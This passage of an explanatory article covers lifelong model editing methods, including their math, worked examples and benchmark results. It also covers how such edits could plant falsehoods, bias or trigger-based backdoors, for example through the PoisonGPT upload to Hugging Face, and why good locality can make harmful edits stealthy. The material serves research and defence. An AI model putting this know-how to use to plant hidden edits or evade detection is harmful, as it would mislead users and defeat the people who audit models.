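# Lifelong model editing and malicious edits: how unrelated behaviour is preserved, and whether that hides harm

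## What model editing is, and what makes an edit malicious

Model editing is the practice of changing how a trained language model responds to chosen inputs without retraining it. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts go out of date. Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany on 6 May 2025, so a model whose training text ends before then will tend to name Scholz. An editing method makes a small, targeted change, often to the numbers (the "weights") in only one or a few of the model's layers. Afterwards the model should name Merz and otherwise behave as before. Anyone who can make this correction can also use the same software to make the model give a false name.

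### What an edit should change and what it should leave alone

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, has as chancellor, Olaf Scholz). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write an edit as $(s, r, o \to o^*)$ in their survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. The subject and relation stay the same, and a new object $o^*$ replaces the old object $o$.

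The edited prompt might be "The chancellor of Germany is". The new answer should also appear for rewordings such as "Who heads the German government?" The edit should not touch the chancellor of Austria, the capital of Germany or the model's ability to write a cover letter. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) puts this ideal into a rule with two cases. Let $M$ be the original model, $M^*$ the edited one, $y_k$ the new answer, and $R_k$ the set that holds the edited prompt and every prompt related to it. Then the rule is:

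$$M^*(x) = y_k \ \text{ for } x \in R_k, \qquad M^*(x) = M(x) \ \text{ for every other } x$$

It is hard to define which prompts are "related" to an edit. "Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023?" shares nearly all its words with the edited prompt, but the right answer is still Scholz. "Which party does the German chancellor belong to?" now has a different answer, though nobody asked the editor to change it and the new answer isn't Merz. No formula settles such cases, so whoever builds the test decides which answers the edit should change.

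Three measures follow from the rule. Reliability, which some papers call efficacy, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generality is how often it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is how far its behaviour on unrelated inputs stays the same. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) lists general capabilities as a further criterion, meaning whether the model can still reason, follow instructions and write fluently as edits accumulate. A model can lose some of these abilities and still pass a locality test made of short factual questions.

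Most early tests used single edits, changing one fact and then measuring the effect. Batch editing computes many edits together in one update. Lifelong editing, also called sequential editing, applies edits one after another, each to the model the last one produced. In Jung and colleagues' notation, the model after edit number $t$ is $\theta_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}, e_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $e_t$ the requested edit and $\mathcal{E}$ the editing method. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) considered hundreds to thousands of edits to a model in use, and required the model to retain its earlier edits as well as its original behaviour. This is much harder because, as *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains, off-target changes too small to matter in a single-edit test can accumulate, and later edits can partly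 overwrite earlier ones.

Model editing usually targets facts, but it can target other behaviour too. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) counts any targeted, local change of behaviour as model editing, including changes that stop a model from giving out private or harmful information. This broad definition matters for misuse because refusing to answer is also a behaviour that someone can edit.

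### Why operators might edit, and whether they do

The usual reason for editing a model rather than retraining it is cost. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 specialised processors and cost more than 2.4 million dollars. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues warn that it changes weights without constraint and can make the model lose knowledge it already had. Editing can be much faster. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing, that a method called MEND changes ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter model in under seven seconds, once its developers have trained a helper network to predict the weight changes. MEMIT, which needs no helper network, takes almost 170 seconds for the same job.

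The more serious alternative is retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged, looks up current text and adds it to the prompt. *K-Edit* (2025) argues for editing because an edited model has the same architecture and runs on the same code, so any system built around the original can use it without changes, whereas retrieval adds delay and changes how the whole system works. In *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), tests of existing editors suggest that changing weights to update knowledge may do more harm than good. The paper recommends keeping the weights frozen and supplying new facts as context. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey, concludes that editing suits minor updates, because large numbers of edits cause side effects and gradual forgetting. Retrieval looks like the easier way to update who the German chancellor is, at least in a product that already searches the web.

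It is hard to establish how many operators edit models in real products, and well-documented cases are lacking. Researchers often give deployment as the reason for their work but far less often report on one. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*, for instance, only proposes using edits to keep a software recommender current. The methods also may not be ready. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues tested single edits under conditions closer to real question answering and measured 38.5% success, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The risk from malicious edits doesn't depend entirely on whether operators edit their models, because an attacker can edit a model even if its developer never would.

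### The machinery

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of those steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ means the tokens already written. The edit in the running example succeeds when "Friedrich Merz" becomes more probable than "Olaf Scholz" after the edited prompt.

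KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. Some invented numbers give a feel for it. Suppose that the original model, on the capital of Germany, gives Berlin 95% and Bonn 5%, and that the edited model gives 90% and 10%. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.017. If the same edit moves the chancellor from 90% Scholz and 10% Merz to 5% and 95%, the divergence there is about 2.4. Berlin stays the top answer throughout, so a test that reads only the top answer would register no change at all on that question.

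The weights that editors most often change sit in the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Wang and colleagues write a feed-forward layer as

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \text{GELU}(hW_1)\,W_2$$

The first weight matrix, $W_1$, and a simple nonlinear function, GELU, turn the incoming vector $h$ into a second vector, called the key. The second matrix, $W_2$, turns the key into an output vector, called the value. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) Wang and colleagues credit earlier research with finding that these layers act as a memory, in the sense that the value returned for a particular key adds stored information. When the prompt mentions the chancellor of Germany, the value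 pushes the model towards "Scholz".

One matrix serves every key, so changing the value for one key tends to shift the values of similar keys too. This causes most of the difficulty of locality. Locate-then-edit methods face this difficulty because they find the layers that seem to hold a fact and change those layers' weights by a formula. ROME, the best known, writes one new key–value pair into one layer, and MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers. Other editors leave the original weights alone and store edits in a side memory that the model uses only for matching inputs.

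The last tool is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part measures how far the incoming key points along a direction $u$, then returns an output direction $v$ scaled by that amount and by a strength $\sigma$. Such a part is called rank-one, and a ROME edit adds exactly one rank-one matrix to the layer. Someone with a reference model, a trusted copy from before any edit, can isolate the addition by subtracting the old matrix from the new one. Without that copy, the addition is hard to separate from everything else the matrix stores.

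### What makes an edit malicious

A malicious edit is one made to plant falsehood, bias, unsafe behaviour or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The definition depends on the editor's purpose because the same procedure can make benign and malicious edits. In December 2026, for example, it could correct a model by replacing Scholz with Merz as Germany's chancellor, or plant a falsehood by doing the reverse. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, 2024) introduces a benchmark based on this distinction, with one benign type of edit and five harmful types.

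*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts malicious edits by content into misinformation, bias and safety violations. Youssef and colleagues give a similar list that adds backdoors, such as one that makes a bank's model approve any loan application containing the attacker's trigger. Widespread harm is easier to detect than a backdoor, which gives evaluators much less evidence. In *AI Integrity*, which covers deliberate subversion of models in general, the think tank IAPS considers systematic political bias the least worrying form because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily.

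The purpose of an edit is also hard to prove. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) warns of false facts inserted deliberately, and of honest edits that conflict with one another or that a model applies too broadly. A wrong answer about the chancellor could come from either kind of edit, or from a model that nobody has edited.

An attacker, like an honest editor, wants the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs to stay the same. In Mao and colleagues' threat model, the planted content should override what the model knew while everything else looks normal. They conclude that malicious edits largely preserve general capabilities and are therefore difficult to detect, but their results make this less clear. When they used ROME on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the success rate rose from 22% to 99%, while locality, which measures how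 well unrelated behaviour is preserved, was about 42%. Someone checking the model's unrelated behaviour could notice that much disturbance.

### Who could make one

The route most exposed to malicious edits is the redistribution of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. They found a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one intermediary, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than any original developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that these models are often modified many times, across jurisdictions, and that nobody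 can monitor them centrally or recall them. Youssef and colleagues point out that hosting platforms don't verify publishers' claims about how they modified a model. An uploader could offer a model that really is better at summarising news but also contains a planted falsehood.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security demonstrated what a redistributor of a model can do. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a public benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so it was unlikely to catch a false claim about the moon landing. The demonstration shows that a narrow edit can pass an irrelevant test, but leaves open whether a search aimed at edits would have detected this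 one.

An insider with write access to the weights could edit models that their developers never publish. Youssef and colleagues answer the objection that most people use proprietary systems by pointing out that nothing guarantees an employee won't edit one. An intruder with stolen credentials could do the same. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the British defence think tank RUSI considers write access to a model's internals particularly dangerous because an adversary could use it to corrupt behaviour "invisibly and permanently". This is a warning about what such access permits, and no measured attack supports the claim that the corruption would be invisible.

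The third party never touches the weights. If an operator runs an editing pipeline, someone who can submit requests to it, or write to the sources it reads, could make the operator's own software install a false fact. The recommender in *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* builds its edits automatically from service registries, documentation and usage data, and outsiders may well contribute to such sources. This route is the most speculative because it exists only where operators run such pipelines.

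A defender's position differs in each case. Someone who suspects a redistributor can often download the original developer's weights and use them as the reference model. A company worried about insiders can use its own saved copies, provided the insider couldn't alter those too. In the pipeline case, the operator expects legitimate edits to change the weights, and the malicious edit is mixed in with them.

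Youssef and colleagues think preserving unrelated behaviour also hides harm. They define stealth as leaving irrelevant knowledge and general capabilities intact, which is nearly the definition of locality. On that view, every improvement in locality removes side effects that would have revealed a harmful edit. The opposing view is that the edit itself can still be detected in the probabilities behind an answer, the model's internal activations or the weights. Youssef's own group began that line of work with *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), the first paper to propose detecting edits as a task.

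## The case for editing weights repeatedly

The better locality can get, the better a harmful edit could hide behind it. Early lifelong editors that changed a model's weights tended to wreck it within a few hundred or a few thousand edits, but more recent results are much better. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time, and the edited model then gave the new answer to 92.5% of the edited prompts. Its locality score was 20.8, less than one point below the 21.6 scored by GRACE, a side-memory editor that leaves the original weights unchanged. Even the unedited model scores far below 100 on this test, apparently because the test counts matches with the benchmark's answers, which the original model rarely gives.

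### One objective behind three editors

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods that solve versions of the same problem. They change $W_0$, the matrix that turns keys into values in a feed-forward layer. Keys are written as column vectors, so the value for a key $k$ is $W_0k$.

For the chancellor edit, the key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject, "Germany". The editor then uses gradient descent to search for a value that would make the model continue with "Friedrich Merz" if the layer returned it. The keys of all the requested edits become the columns of a matrix $K$, and their target values become the columns of $V$. Two more matrices, $K_0$ and $V_0$, hold the keys and values that the model should keep. Editors estimate these from a sample because nobody can list everything a model knows. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026)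 reports that the usual sample size is 100,000, and that processing it for Llama 3 8B takes about 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

The editor wants a change $\Delta$ that fits the new pairs and holds the old ones. Liu and colleagues take MEMIT's version of this goal and put an adjustable weight on each half:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = \lambda_1 \|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

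The double bars mean the sum of squared entries. The original matrix already satisfies $W_0K_0 = V_0$, so the second half reduces to $\lambda_2\|\Delta K_0\|^2$, the total disturbance to the protected values. Let $R = V - W_0K$ be the residuals, meaning how far the value of each edit key has to move. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta\,(\lambda_1 KK^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top) = \lambda_1 RK^\top$$

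and therefore

$$\Delta = \lambda_1 RK^\top(\lambda_1 KK^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}$$

Once the editor has the target values, the weight change takes a single matrix calculation and no training run. The factor $RK^\top$ writes each residual along its own key. The inverse then tilts the update away from directions that the protected keys use heavily. With a single edit, and with $C = K_0K_0^\top$, the formula simplifies to

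$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{\lambda_2/\lambda_1 + k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The editors differ in how they set the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$. ROME corresponds to a ratio of zero. Then $\Delta k = r$, so the edit reaches its target exactly and the protected values take whatever disturbance is left over. MEMIT keeps the ratio finite (its default settings are $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 15{,}000$), and an edit may stop short of its target if reaching it would disturb too much else. AlphaEdit corresponds to the opposite extreme from ROME, where $\lambda_2$ grows without limit and the protected values may not move at all. Liu and colleagues show that the update then becomes

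$$\Delta = RK^\top P\,(PKK^\top P + \mu I)^{-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable, and $P$ is a null-space projection, which leaves only the part of a vector that is perpendicular to all the protected keys.

### A worked example

A layer with two-entry keys and one output is enough to show the trade-off. Let the protected key, say for the capital of Germany, be $(1, 0)$, and let the edit key, say for Germany's chancellor, be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The edit must raise the output for its key by 1. An update is also a pair of numbers, and it changes the output for a key by the dot product of the update and the key.

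The smallest update that works is $(0.6, 0.8)$, since $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. It also raises the protected output by 0.6, because the two keys overlap. Null-space projection rules out any change along $(1, 0)$, which leaves updates of the form $(0, a)$. To raise the edit output by 1, $0.8a$ must equal 1, so the update is $(0, 1.25)$. This update leaves the protected output unchanged, but its length is 1.25 instead of 1.

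The projected update grows steeply as the keys get closer. With an edit key of $(0.96, 0.28)$, the smallest update would shift the protected output by 0.96, nearly as much as the edit itself. The projected update still leaves that output unchanged, but is now about $(0, 3.57)$, so avoiding the visible side effect requires a larger change in the weights.

The projection also protects only the keys on the list. A bystander key at $(0, 1)$ that was left off the list would shift by 0.28 under the smallest update and by 3.57 under the projected one. AlphaEdit's safety therefore depends on how well the sample used to build $K_0$ represents the model's knowledge.

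### Why repeated edits fail

The first edit changed the weights by $(0, 1.25)$. A second request has the key $(0, 1)$ and should also raise its output by 1 from the original level. If the editor ignores the first edit, it adds $(0, 1)$, for a total change of $(0, 2.25)$. The second output is then 2.25 above its original level instead of 1, because the first edit had already raised it by 1.25. The first output is now 1.8 above its original level instead of 1, so the second edit has also spoiled the first.

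Over thousands of edits, this overlap causes two kinds of damage. Later edits overwrite earlier ones, which researchers call forgetting. The weights also drift so far from their trained values that the model loses general abilities and, in the worst case, can no longer handle language. This is called model collapse, and it makes all the edits useless too.

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of damage on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, a standard benchmark whose edits replace true facts with false ones. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 of 10,000 sequential edits. Edit success fell sharply, as did the model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, so the model could hold that many new facts, and the sequential editors failed because of how they added them.

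The table sorts sequential editors by how much of their own history they use. The third column continues the example, with changes along the protected direction still forbidden. The last column gives the upper bounds Liu and colleagues proved on how much the weights can grow in size.

| Update rule | What it uses besides the protected keys | Change along the second axis after two edits | Bound on weight growth after $t$ edits |
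|---|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic (MEMIT, applied repeatedly) | Nothing | 2.25 | Proportional to $t$ |
| History-regularised (AlphaEdit) | Keys of earlier edits | 1.86 | Proportional to $1 + \log t$ |
| Batch-equivalent | Keys of earlier edits, and their effect on the new key | 1.10 | The same for every $t$ |

The bounds are easiest to understand if someone keeps sending the same request, "raise this output by 1". A history-agnostic editor adds about the same amount every time. A history-regularised editor has one more earlier edit to protect each time, so its additions shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows logarithmically. A batch-equivalent editor accounts for the earlier increase and adds almost nothing. After 10,000 edits, $1 + \log t$ is only about 10, which explains why AlphaEdit lasts longer than MEMIT in most tests.

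These are worst-case limits, and they hold only while keys and residuals stay below a fixed size. A failing model breaks that condition, because growing weights produce larger keys and residuals, which produce larger updates. When Liu and colleagues ran a history-regularised version of MEMIT, the model's weights began growing much faster than logarithmically at around 6,000 edits, and its language ability and editing success dropped at the same point.

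Several groups have tried to slow the growth by trimming each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. This makes each update smaller but doesn't change how the updates add up. Liu and colleagues tested four such methods, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE, on a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit. Trimming delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits, and stronger trimming made the edits less successful.

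### Matching batch editing exactly

The batch-equivalent rule follows from the closed form in a few lines. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total change after $j$ edits, and $A_j$ the matrix that the closed form inverts. A new edit with key $k$ and residual $r$, both computed with the original model, adds one term to each side of the equation that defines the solution:

$$\Delta_{j+1}(A_j + \lambda_1 kk^\top) = \Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1 rk^\top$$

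The bracket on the left is the new matrix $A_{j+1}$. Replacing $A_j$ on the right with $A_{j+1} - \lambda_1 kk^\top$ and rearranging gives

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The term $\Delta_jk$ is the change that earlier edits already make to the output for the new key, and the editor writes only the difference between that and the change the new edit needs. In the example, the second output should rise by 1 but has already risen by 1.25, so the correction is negative and reduces the total rise to about 1.10. The first output ends up 0.88 above its original level. Neither is exactly right, because the two edits share one free direction, but making both edits together would give the same result, so their order no longer matters.

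On Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT held up well on CounterFact and ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, success on CounterFact fell from 98.8% to 91.3% and generality from 54.4% to 49.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, went from 72.5% to 70.5%. On ZsRE, locality fell only from 38.2 to 37.2. The overall size of the weights in the first of the five edited layers still rose from 170 to 212 in the CounterFact run. A bound that doesn't depend on $t$ limits this growth but doesn't prevent it.

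The equivalence is exact only if the editor changes one layer, or treats each of several layers as a separate problem. MEMIT's usual procedure links the layers, so changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones. With linked layers, Liu and colleagues' update gave the new answer 89.7% of the time on CounterFact, compared with 92.1% for true batch editing. Recomputing the target values with the current model raised the update's rate to 93.8%.

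Rounding error is the other limit. In a fast version that updates the inverse matrix step by step, accumulated error reduced success to 81.2% after 10,000 edits. Recomputing the total change from the original weights each time eliminated this error. This method requires keeping a copy of every original matrix it changes, which takes about one gigabyte for five layers of Llama 3 8B. The copies also serve as a partial reference model for anyone checking the edits.

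### Lifelong normalisation and a million edits

A different line of work drops the protected keys. *ULTRAEDIT* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an editor that needs no sample of old knowledge, no helper network and no marked subject in the prompt. For each edit, UltraEdit runs the model once on the prompt with the desired answer and records the key $h$ and the gradient $v$ at each layer it will change. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the layer's output would most increase the model's error on the new answer. The editor moves the output in the opposite direction, so it can skip the slow search for a target value.

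Before using these vectors, UltraEdit normalises them. It keeps a running mean $m$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$ over every edit so far, and replaces each gradient with

$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}$$

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this step lifelong normalisation. The editor then solves a regression much like the earlier one:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta H - \tilde V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

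The columns of $H$ are the keys of the current batch, and the columns of $\tilde V$ are the normalised gradients, reversed in sign and scaled. The penalty on $\|\Delta\|^2$ discourages large changes equally in every direction, and the formula has no term for the model's existing knowledge.

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation of why this works anyway. The gradients of different edits share a common part, perhaps a general push towards the style of answer that scores well on the benchmark. If that part stays in, every update moves the weights partly in the same direction, and these movements add up. Normalisation removes it by subtracting the mean, leaving what is specific to each edit, so updates for unrelated facts are nearly perpendicular. Ten thousand updates of length 1 move the weights by 10,000 if they all point the same way, but by only 100, the square root of that, if they are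 all perpendicular to one another. In tests on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, they found that the similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with normalisation and moved well away from zero without it.

Ma and colleagues also found that early edits help later ones. The second half of a sequence went worse when they ran it alone than when they ran it after the first half. They think this is because the running averages become more accurate as edits accumulate. Accurate averages give well-behaved updates, which change the model slowly enough for the averages to stay accurate. Their editor, StableEdit, builds on this with a warm-up period before the real edits and a fuller normalisation that also accounts for correlations between gradient entries. A variant that used 100 warm-up examples to set the averages, but not to edit the model, did almost as well as the full version,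 which is good evidence that the averages matter and the extra practice edits don't.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the one for batch-equivalent editing. It limits the expected size of each update but not their total. It also assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues. Ma and colleagues support this assumption by showing that their running averages settle down, but a running average does so almost by construction, since each new batch makes up a smaller share of it.

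When normalisation was switched off, the edits failed to take effect and the model stayed essentially intact. Ma and colleagues describe the result as a collapse. Success on Mistral 7B fell from 78.90% to 39.13%, but the unedited model scores 39.14% on the same questions because it already answers some of them correctly. Locality also returned to within 0.01 points of its unedited value. The raw gradients are tiny, and dividing by their standard deviation enlarges them at least a hundredfold, so without normalisation the updates shrank almost to nothing.

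The model collapsed in one of Gu and colleagues' own tests, when they kept normalisation but stopped updating the averages. Success fell to 1.11% and locality to 0.07%, far below the unedited model. Normalisation enlarges the gradients, which makes the updates big enough to work. Out-of-date averages still do this but no longer remove the part the gradients have in common, so on Ma and colleagues' account large errors pile up in the same direction and destroy the model.

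Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench, a set of more than two million edits drawn from the public database Wikidata, and used UltraEdit to apply a million of them to each of four open models. Llama 3 8B then gave the new answer to 83.1% of the edited questions and 79.2% of the rewordings, compared with 85.7% and 81.3% after 20,000 edits. Ma and colleagues reached two million edits on the same benchmark without a collapse, using both UltraEdit and StableEdit. They timed UltraEdit at 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, compared with about six seconds for AlphaEdit. At UltraEdit's rate, a million edits take less than a day.

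The million-edit runs applied edits in batches of 100, so they updated the model 10,000 times, as often as Liu and colleagues' runs with single edits. The difference between edits and updates matters for RLEdit, an editor that uses a trained helper network and lifelong normalisation. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it reached 91% success on Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits in batches of 100, which is 200 updates. When Liu and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark and model with one edit at a time, it scored zero at 6,000 edits. Saving up corrections and applying them weekly is easier than applying each one as it comes in.

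The evidence that the rest of the model stays intact is also incomplete. Gu and colleagues tested general abilities after up to 20,000 edits and found almost no change, and Ma and colleagues did the same up to 30,000. Neither group reports such tests at a million edits. At that scale they report accuracy on unrelated questions, which rose from about 27% for the unedited Llama 3 8B to 76%. The improvement may be welcome, but strict locality would have left the answers unchanged, and a rise of nearly 50 points means that the model changed its answers to at least about half of the unrelated questions. The edits seem to have taught it something general, such as the form of answer that the benchmark expects.

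### Choosing where to edit

Most locate-then-edit methods change the same few layers for every fact. This choice comes from an experiment that preceded ROME's edits, in which researchers corrupted the input with random noise, restored the model's internal activity piece by piece, and noted which restorations brought back the right answer. Restoring the early feed-forward layers had the strongest effect, and editors usually change layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. Eskandar and colleagues point out that the experiment covered a single model design and dataset, and that the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time but attributed the effect only to the middle one.

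The LOKI editor chooses layers separately for each edit. It runs the model once and scores every layer by how strongly its activity depends on the final output, minus how strongly it depends on the raw input. It then edits the layers with the highest scores. Over 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, LOKI mostly chose late layers, which the fixed-layer method never edits. If edits for different facts go to different layers, they have fewer chances to interfere with each other.

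LOKI also replaces AlphaEdit's 56 hours of preparation with a calculation on the weights. In Llama 3 8B, the edited matrices take keys with 14,336 entries and return values with 4,096, so each matrix must map at least 10,240 independent directions to zero. LOKI confines its updates to those directions. Eskandar and colleagues justify this with a theorem that if no training key has a component along a direction, the trained matrix maps that direction to zero. Guaranteeing that old knowledge is preserved would require the converse, that no old key has a component along the directions the matrix maps to zero, and the theorem doesn't establish this. An old key could have such a component, and the update could then change the matrix's output for that key.

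LOKI still works fairly well in practice. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, its locality was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for AlphaEdit. Removing only the projection lowered LOKI's locality to 0.49. The directions LOKI uses are also clearly closer than random directions to those AlphaEdit leaves free for edits. AlphaEdit did better on the Temporal dataset, which tests facts unlike those in training, scoring 0.97 to LOKI's 0.81 after 75 edits to GPT-J. None of these tests goes beyond 1,000 edits, so LOKI's results support choosing layers for each edit more than they support the claim that it can withstand a very large number of edits.

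### When facts share directions

All these methods need directions that stored facts don't already use, and there may not be any. Many researchers think that neural networks use superposition, which means they represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions by having concepts share directions. If superposition applies to stored facts, lossless editing is impossible, because every direction an editor could use already represents something else.

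The problem appears in the two-dimensional example once $(0, 1)$ is protected as well as $(1, 0)$. An update $(a, b)$ shifts the two protected outputs by $a$ and $b$, so only $(0, 0)$ leaves both unchanged, and projection cannot make the edit. ROME would apply $(0.6, 0.8)$, which shifts the protected outputs by 0.6 and 0.8. MEMIT's formula with equal weights gives $(0.3, 0.4)$, which halves those shifts but also makes only half of the edit.

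In a real model, a sample of 100,000 protected keys can easily fill a space of 14,336 dimensions, and Eskandar and colleagues note that AlphaEdit may find no exact null space. AlphaEdit then treats directions as free if the protected keys use them only weakly. Edits therefore cause a small disturbance in practice, where the derivation has none, and these disturbances can accumulate.

One reply is that a model doesn't need lossless editing. A little leakage spread over many facts may never change a top answer, just as Berlin stayed first when it fell from 95% to 90%. Another reply is that crowding is mild at realistic scales. The batch-equivalent update gives the same result as computing all the edits together, so the order of the edits can't explain the decline on Qwen3-8B from 98.8% to 91.3%. That decline is close to a direct measurement of the effect of fitting 9,000 more facts into the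 same layers, and it is modest.

A matrix with 14,336 input dimensions can satisfy at most that many independent constraints exactly, so a million edits spread over a handful of layers must rely on approximation and on whatever the edits have in common. This limit means the editing isn't strictly "lossless", but the practical case for making thousands of edits still holds, at least on the small open models in these tests, most of which have six to eight billion parameters.

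Crowding is mainly a problem for operators with many corrections to make, since an attacker who wants to plant one false fact needs very little room. Eskandar and colleagues measured locality between 0.96 and 0.99 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit after a single edit to Llama 3 8B. Mao and colleagues found only 42% for ROME on the same model in *EditRisk-Bench*, but the two groups tested locality with different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

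## The case for storing edits beside the model

A side-memory editor leaves the model's weight matrix unchanged, so it doesn't need free directions in it. When no stored edit matches an input, the original model answers, so unrelated behaviour should stay the same however many edits accumulate. The method therefore depends on the matching, often called routing, which must apply an edit about Germany's chancellor to a reworded question about that chancellor but not to a question about Austria's. Storing edits separately also supports the safety claim that someone who finds a harmful edit in the memory can simply remove it.

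### How GRACE stores an edit

GRACE wraps one layer of the model in a lookup table, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call a codebook. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius.

Suppose the model names Olaf Scholz as chancellor and an operator flags the mistake. GRACE runs the prompt through the model and saves the vector that enters the wrapped layer at the prompt's last token as the key. It then uses gradient descent, with 100 steps in the original experiments, to find a value that replaces the layer's normal output and makes the model answer "Friedrich Merz". The radius starts at a preset size, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$.

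For each later prompt, GRACE finds the key $k_i$ nearest to the incoming vector $h$ and checks whether it is close enough:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ are the value and radius stored with that key, and $f$ is the original layer.

If a new edit's distance to the nearest key is more than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$, GRACE adds a new entry. If the edit is closer and has the same answer as the old one, GRACE expands the old radius by $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ without adding an entry. If it is closer but the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

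### Two keys and three questions

An example with invented two-entry vectors shows what the radius does. Two keys each have a radius of 1. The key at $(0, 0)$ stores Merz as the chancellor of Germany, and the key at $(4, 3)$ stores Astana, called Nur-Sultan until 2022, as the capital of Kazakhstan.

| Question | Vector | Distance to chancellor key | Distance to capital key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
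| Who is the chancellor of Germany? | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 4.5 | Stored answer, Merz |
| Who heads the German government? | (0.72, 0.96) | 1.2 | 3.9 | Original answer, Scholz |
| Who is the chancellor of Austria? | (1.12, −0.84) | 1.4 | 4.8 | Original answer |

With a radius of 1.3, the model would answer the reworded question correctly without changing its answer about Austria. With a radius of 1.5, it would name Merz as chancellor of Austria. A wider radius catches more rewordings but also affects more unrelated inputs. In a real model there may be no radius that works, because some rewordings can lie further from the key than some unrelated questions.

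GRACE's update rules don't remove this problem. If the operator reports the failed rewording, GRACE expands the chancellor radius from 1 to 2, because the answer is the same and the distance is under 2. That radius now covers the Austrian question. When the operator reports that error too, the answers differ, so GRACE divides the space between the two keys and gives each a radius of 0.7. The Austrian answer is right again, but the reworded German question, at a distance of 1.2, is again answered with Scholz. The later edit has undone the earlier one without changing the earlier edit's stored value.

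### GRACE on small and larger models

Hartvigsen and colleagues first tested GRACE on small models. They made 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, to a version of T5 with 60 million parameters. Afterwards the model scored 0.96 on the edited questions, while its score on its original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69. The codebook needed only 137 entries because many edits shared an entry. For example, one entry covered five ways of asking which war Carlos W. Colby fought in.

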